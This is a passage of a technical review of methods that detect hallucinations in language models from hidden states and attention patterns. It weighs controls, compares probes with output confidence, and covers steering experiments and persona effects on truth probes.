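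As another control, *The First Token Knows* (2026) removes the linear effect of correctness from both a confidence score and the answer length, then measures the remaining correlation between the two. Almost none remained on the PopQA dataset, but on TriviaQA the correlation was still about −0.17 for two of three models. Such checks are even more important for attention features, because many of them, like attention entropy, change with length by construction.

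Style is harder to rule out. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a text-similarity score with no access to the model reaches 0.98 on HaluEval. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the printed formula compares the two answers in a pair with each other, which would give both the same score. If the score actually compares each answer with the reference answer, it uses information that no probe has. The paper's other test is more convincing. A hidden-state probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Style probably accounts for some of this drop, although a model's own errors may also be harder to detect.

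Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had therefore learned no facts. The probe still predicted the real model's errors on financial questions with an AUROC of 0.625, presumably from surface features of the text. A score of 0.70 on such questions is much less impressive compared with this baseline than with chance, which is 0.5. The same control would suit attention-pattern probes.

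A researcher could control for both difficulty and topic by sampling several answers to each question, keeping the questions with both right and wrong answers, and computing AUROC only over pairs of answers to the same question. A probe that uses only the prompt would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives both answers in a pair the same score. Any higher AUROC would have to come from information in the answer.

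### Errors that use stored knowledge

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states show whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The paper distinguishes two kinds of error. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably using a real association between Obama and the city. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may not be using anything it has learned about her.

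The experiments use closed-book prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, and any incorrect answer counts as a hallucination. To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues block attention from the subject's tokens and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. They call an error associated if the change is larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

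They then intervened at three points along the path of factual recall:

1. They corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens, one layer at a time.
2. They blocked attention from the last token to the subject, in windows of five layers.
3. They corrupted the last token's hidden states.

All three interventions had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, and weaker effects on unassociated errors. The result of the second intervention follows largely from how the researchers sorted the errors, as they acknowledge. They present the other two results as independent evidence, but the first is not very independent, because a subject can influence the last token only through attention.

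The hidden states show the same division. By layer 25, the last-token states of correct answers had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.2, as did those of associated errors. Those of unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5, probably because little information about the particular subject had reached the last token. The silhouette coefficient is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones. In Llama, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors.

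To test detection, the researchers trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind. These are the AUROCs:

| Input | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 | – | – |
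| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | – | – |

The paper gives conflicting results for the missing Mistral entries. In Llama, popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, predicts unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, so those probes may mostly be detecting that a person is obscure.

The labels also make unassociated errors easier to detect from attention, because the researchers selected those errors for their weak dependence on attention to the subject. But the labels don't explain why associated errors are hard to detect. By definition, blocking attention changes associated errors more than it changes the average correct answer. That difference should, if anything, help an attention-pattern probe, yet the probe scored only 0.58. For Llama, hidden states were clearly better, with a 95% confidence interval of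 0.660 to 0.722, compared with 0.525 to 0.634 for attention. The intervals overlap for Mistral. Attention to the subject therefore seems least useful on the errors that hidden-state probes most often miss, although the study did not combine the two inputs or test other attention features.

A score of 0.69 is also too high to support the claim that models "do not encode truthfulness". The last-token probe used only the final layer, which is rarely the best one, so its score may understate what hidden states contain. The paper's revised version claims only that internal states mainly reflect recall, which fits the results better.

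The mix of errors in a benchmark can make the same probe look good or mediocre. If a share $\pi$ of the errors are associated, a probe's overall AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \pi\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{associated}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{unassociated}}$$

About 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects were associated, compared with about 29% on the most popular. A probe that scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on other errors would score 0.93 overall on the least popular subjects and 0.86 on the most popular. Users probably ask more often about well-known subjects, so benchmarks full of obscure ones may overstate how well a probe works in practice.

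*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports this conclusion without using attention to define the errors. It grouped questions by how often the entities in the question and answer occur together. As co-occurrence increased, models gave wrong answers more confidently and repeated them more consistently over ten runs. Every detector it tested also got worse, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest co-occurrence.

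Training a model to refuse questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse prompts that had produced unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but only 28% of prompts that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly.

### Whether probes add to the model's confidence

A model's output probabilities already reveal some uncertainty, so a probe may only be a more elaborate way to measure it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, raised this possibility when some researchers were interpreting disagreements between probes and answers as lies. They compared the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with those of linear probes on three question sets, and described three kinds of disagreement:

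- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. This is another definition of the word, since it depends on the probe.
- In "deception", both are confident, but only the probe is right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends to deceive.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

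"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the probes also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on such examples, its answers were 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe's on science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on yes/no questions.

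Averaging the probabilities from the probe and the model's answer improved on the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy was 84.1% for the answers, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for their average. The model's output therefore contained some information that the probe missed.

Wang tests more directly whether hidden states add information beyond the model's confidence, by looking only at answers the model gives consistently. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters read excerpts from company filings and calculated a number, such as a growth rate. Wang counted any wrong number as an error. The filings supply the evidence, so these errors are closer to contextual hallucinations than to failures of memory.

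An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On the FinQA dataset, confident wrong answers made up 19% of all answers for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The main probe averages the hidden states of the generated tokens two thirds of the way up the model, and another reads the last prompt token before the model answers. The output signals are token probabilities and the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true. These are the AUROCs among confident answers:

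| Model | Best single output signal | Trained combination of output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe beats the best single output signal by 0.13 to 0.15, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. It also beats the trained combination, so access to labels doesn't explain its lead. On a second dataset, TAT-QA, the lead is 0.06 to 0.12, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, and two of the three intervals include zero.

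These results are closer to those of Cheang and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. On associated errors in Llama, answer probability scored 0.49 and the last token's hidden state scored 0.69. Both studies therefore suggest that hidden states contain a modest amount of information about confident errors that output probabilities do not contain.

The probe could be detecting questions that tend to cause mistakes, for example because they need more arithmetic steps, rather than falsehood itself. Most of its advantage is present before the model starts its answer, and for Llama, reading the answer adds almost nothing. Its lead is largest on calculation and sign errors, which would also fit this explanation. Comparing questions with the same number of steps would help settle whether the explanation is right.

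Selecting unanimous answers also doesn't remove all differences in uncertainty. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time has a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of appearing in all eight samples. Wang partly addresses this by removing the linear effect of every confidence measure, after which the probe's score still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38. But the probe transferred less well than a general truth detector should. It lost 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, and it then usually did worse than the output signals.

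### When output confidence wins

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, reached a less favourable result for probes. They tested seven models on 500 closed-book questions from TriviaQA and counted any answer that didn't match the reference as wrong. The probes read the hidden state just before the answer or at one of its first four tokens. Confidence is the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length. These are the AUROCs:

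| Model | Best probe | Confidence | Probe before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Confidence outperforms the probe in Pythia-410M and every larger model. The largest gap is 0.157 in the paper's text but 0.101 in its results table. With 500 questions, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance, but the gaps are larger in the two models with about 7 billion parameters.

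The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast with Wang's results. In a short trivia answer, low token probabilities often mean that the model has several candidate names. A financial answer comes after written reasoning, so the model can copy a wrong result from its own calculation with high probability. Roy and colleagues also had only about 400 training examples per probe, compared with nearly 5,000 for Wang's FinQA probes, so more training data might improve their probes.

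Roy and colleagues see probes as valuable mainly because they can flag a question before the model answers. However, the early signal is weak, and it was significantly stronger before the answer than at the fourth answer token for only two of the seven models tested. Neither difference remains significant after correcting for the seven tests. Roy and colleagues report that Pythia-1.4B's does, but its p-value is 0.012, and the correction requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. A first-token confidence score, like the one in *The First Token Knows*, would also be available just as early, because the computation that produces the last prompt token's hidden state also gives probabilities for the first answer token. Roy and colleagues did not compare their probes with such a score.

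### What failed steering shows

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. They took the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, and added multiples of it at one layer just before the answer. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, on all seven models, and no wrong answers became correct.

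The method is therefore no use for correcting trivia answers in these models, but the direction may still have a causal role. The researchers note that steering at several layers or positions might work where their method failed.

Using corrected answers as the test also has a more basic problem. Steering adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the name of the person who won Best Actor in 1968. If the model never learned the name, no change along a general "wrongness" direction could supply it, even if the probe measured truth perfectly. Steering is more likely to correct an answer when the right one is already available. Lee and colleagues, for example, shifted accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt contains the right answer.

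It would be more informative to measure whether steering makes the model more likely to answer that it doesn't know, or changes the relative probability of the right answer. It would also help to report how often steering changed an answer at all. If it rarely did, the shifts may have been too weak or in the wrong place. If it often replaced one wrong name with another, the direction affects the answer without selecting the true one.

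Successful steering wouldn't prove that a probe detects truth either. A direction could raise accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions by making answers more cautious, without representing whether any particular claim is true.

### Truth probes and personas

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) separates truth from what a model tends to assert. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' outputs for these statements also shifted towards "true". Since the facts had not changed, the probes were at least partly tracking what the assigned character would say.

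Removing the truth directions from the hidden states reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position of the answer matched the answers much more closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A direction can therefore predict an answer well without doing much to produce it. The experiment covers only linear probes, and Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the shift itself. The model may also represent the same information in other directions, in which case removing one direction would understate its importance.

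A persona might also shift a truth probe's scores on every statement, not only on those the character would believe. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also apply linear truth probes to role-playing models in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, and their control can reveal such a general shift. The control, described in the post *When role playing do models believe what they say*, compares two sets of statements that are all false today and cover the same topics. The persona should accept one set and reject the other, so a difference in their scores can't come from present-day truth or from the topic.

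Attention-pattern probes would need an extra control in such an experiment. A persona instruction adds tokens to the prompt, which can change lookback ratios even if the persona doesn't affect the answer. A neutral instruction of the same length would show how much of any change comes from the added text.

### Testing whether attention sinks matter

The evidence for attention-sink features is also correlational, since the SinkProbe researchers did not intervene on the sinks. Cheang and colleagues' attention blocking suggests how to do this:

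1. Use one set of questions to find the heads and sinks on which the probe relies most.
2. On new questions that the model answers correctly, move those attention weights to the average level for wrong answers.
3. Measure the change in the probability of the right answer relative to its main competitors.
4. Make changes of the same size in other heads and at other tokens, and compare the effects.

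Starting from correct answers avoids the problem with Roy and colleagues' steering test, because the model has already produced the fact. The opposite change is also worth trying on wrong answers, but if it fails, the reason could be that the model never learned the correct answer.

Lowering a head's weight on a sink also raises its weights on other tokens, because attention weights sum to one. If the sink's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the other tokens' total weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which doubles their contribution to the head's output. The experiment should therefore have a second version that lowers the sink's weight without raising the others. If only the first version affects the answers, the sink matters because it limits how much the head draws on other tokens. If the second version also affects them, the sink's own value vector matters.

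If neither version changes the answers more than the comparison changes do, the sinks are probably a by-product of whatever causes the errors. Sink scores could still help detect the errors if the correlation held on new questions.
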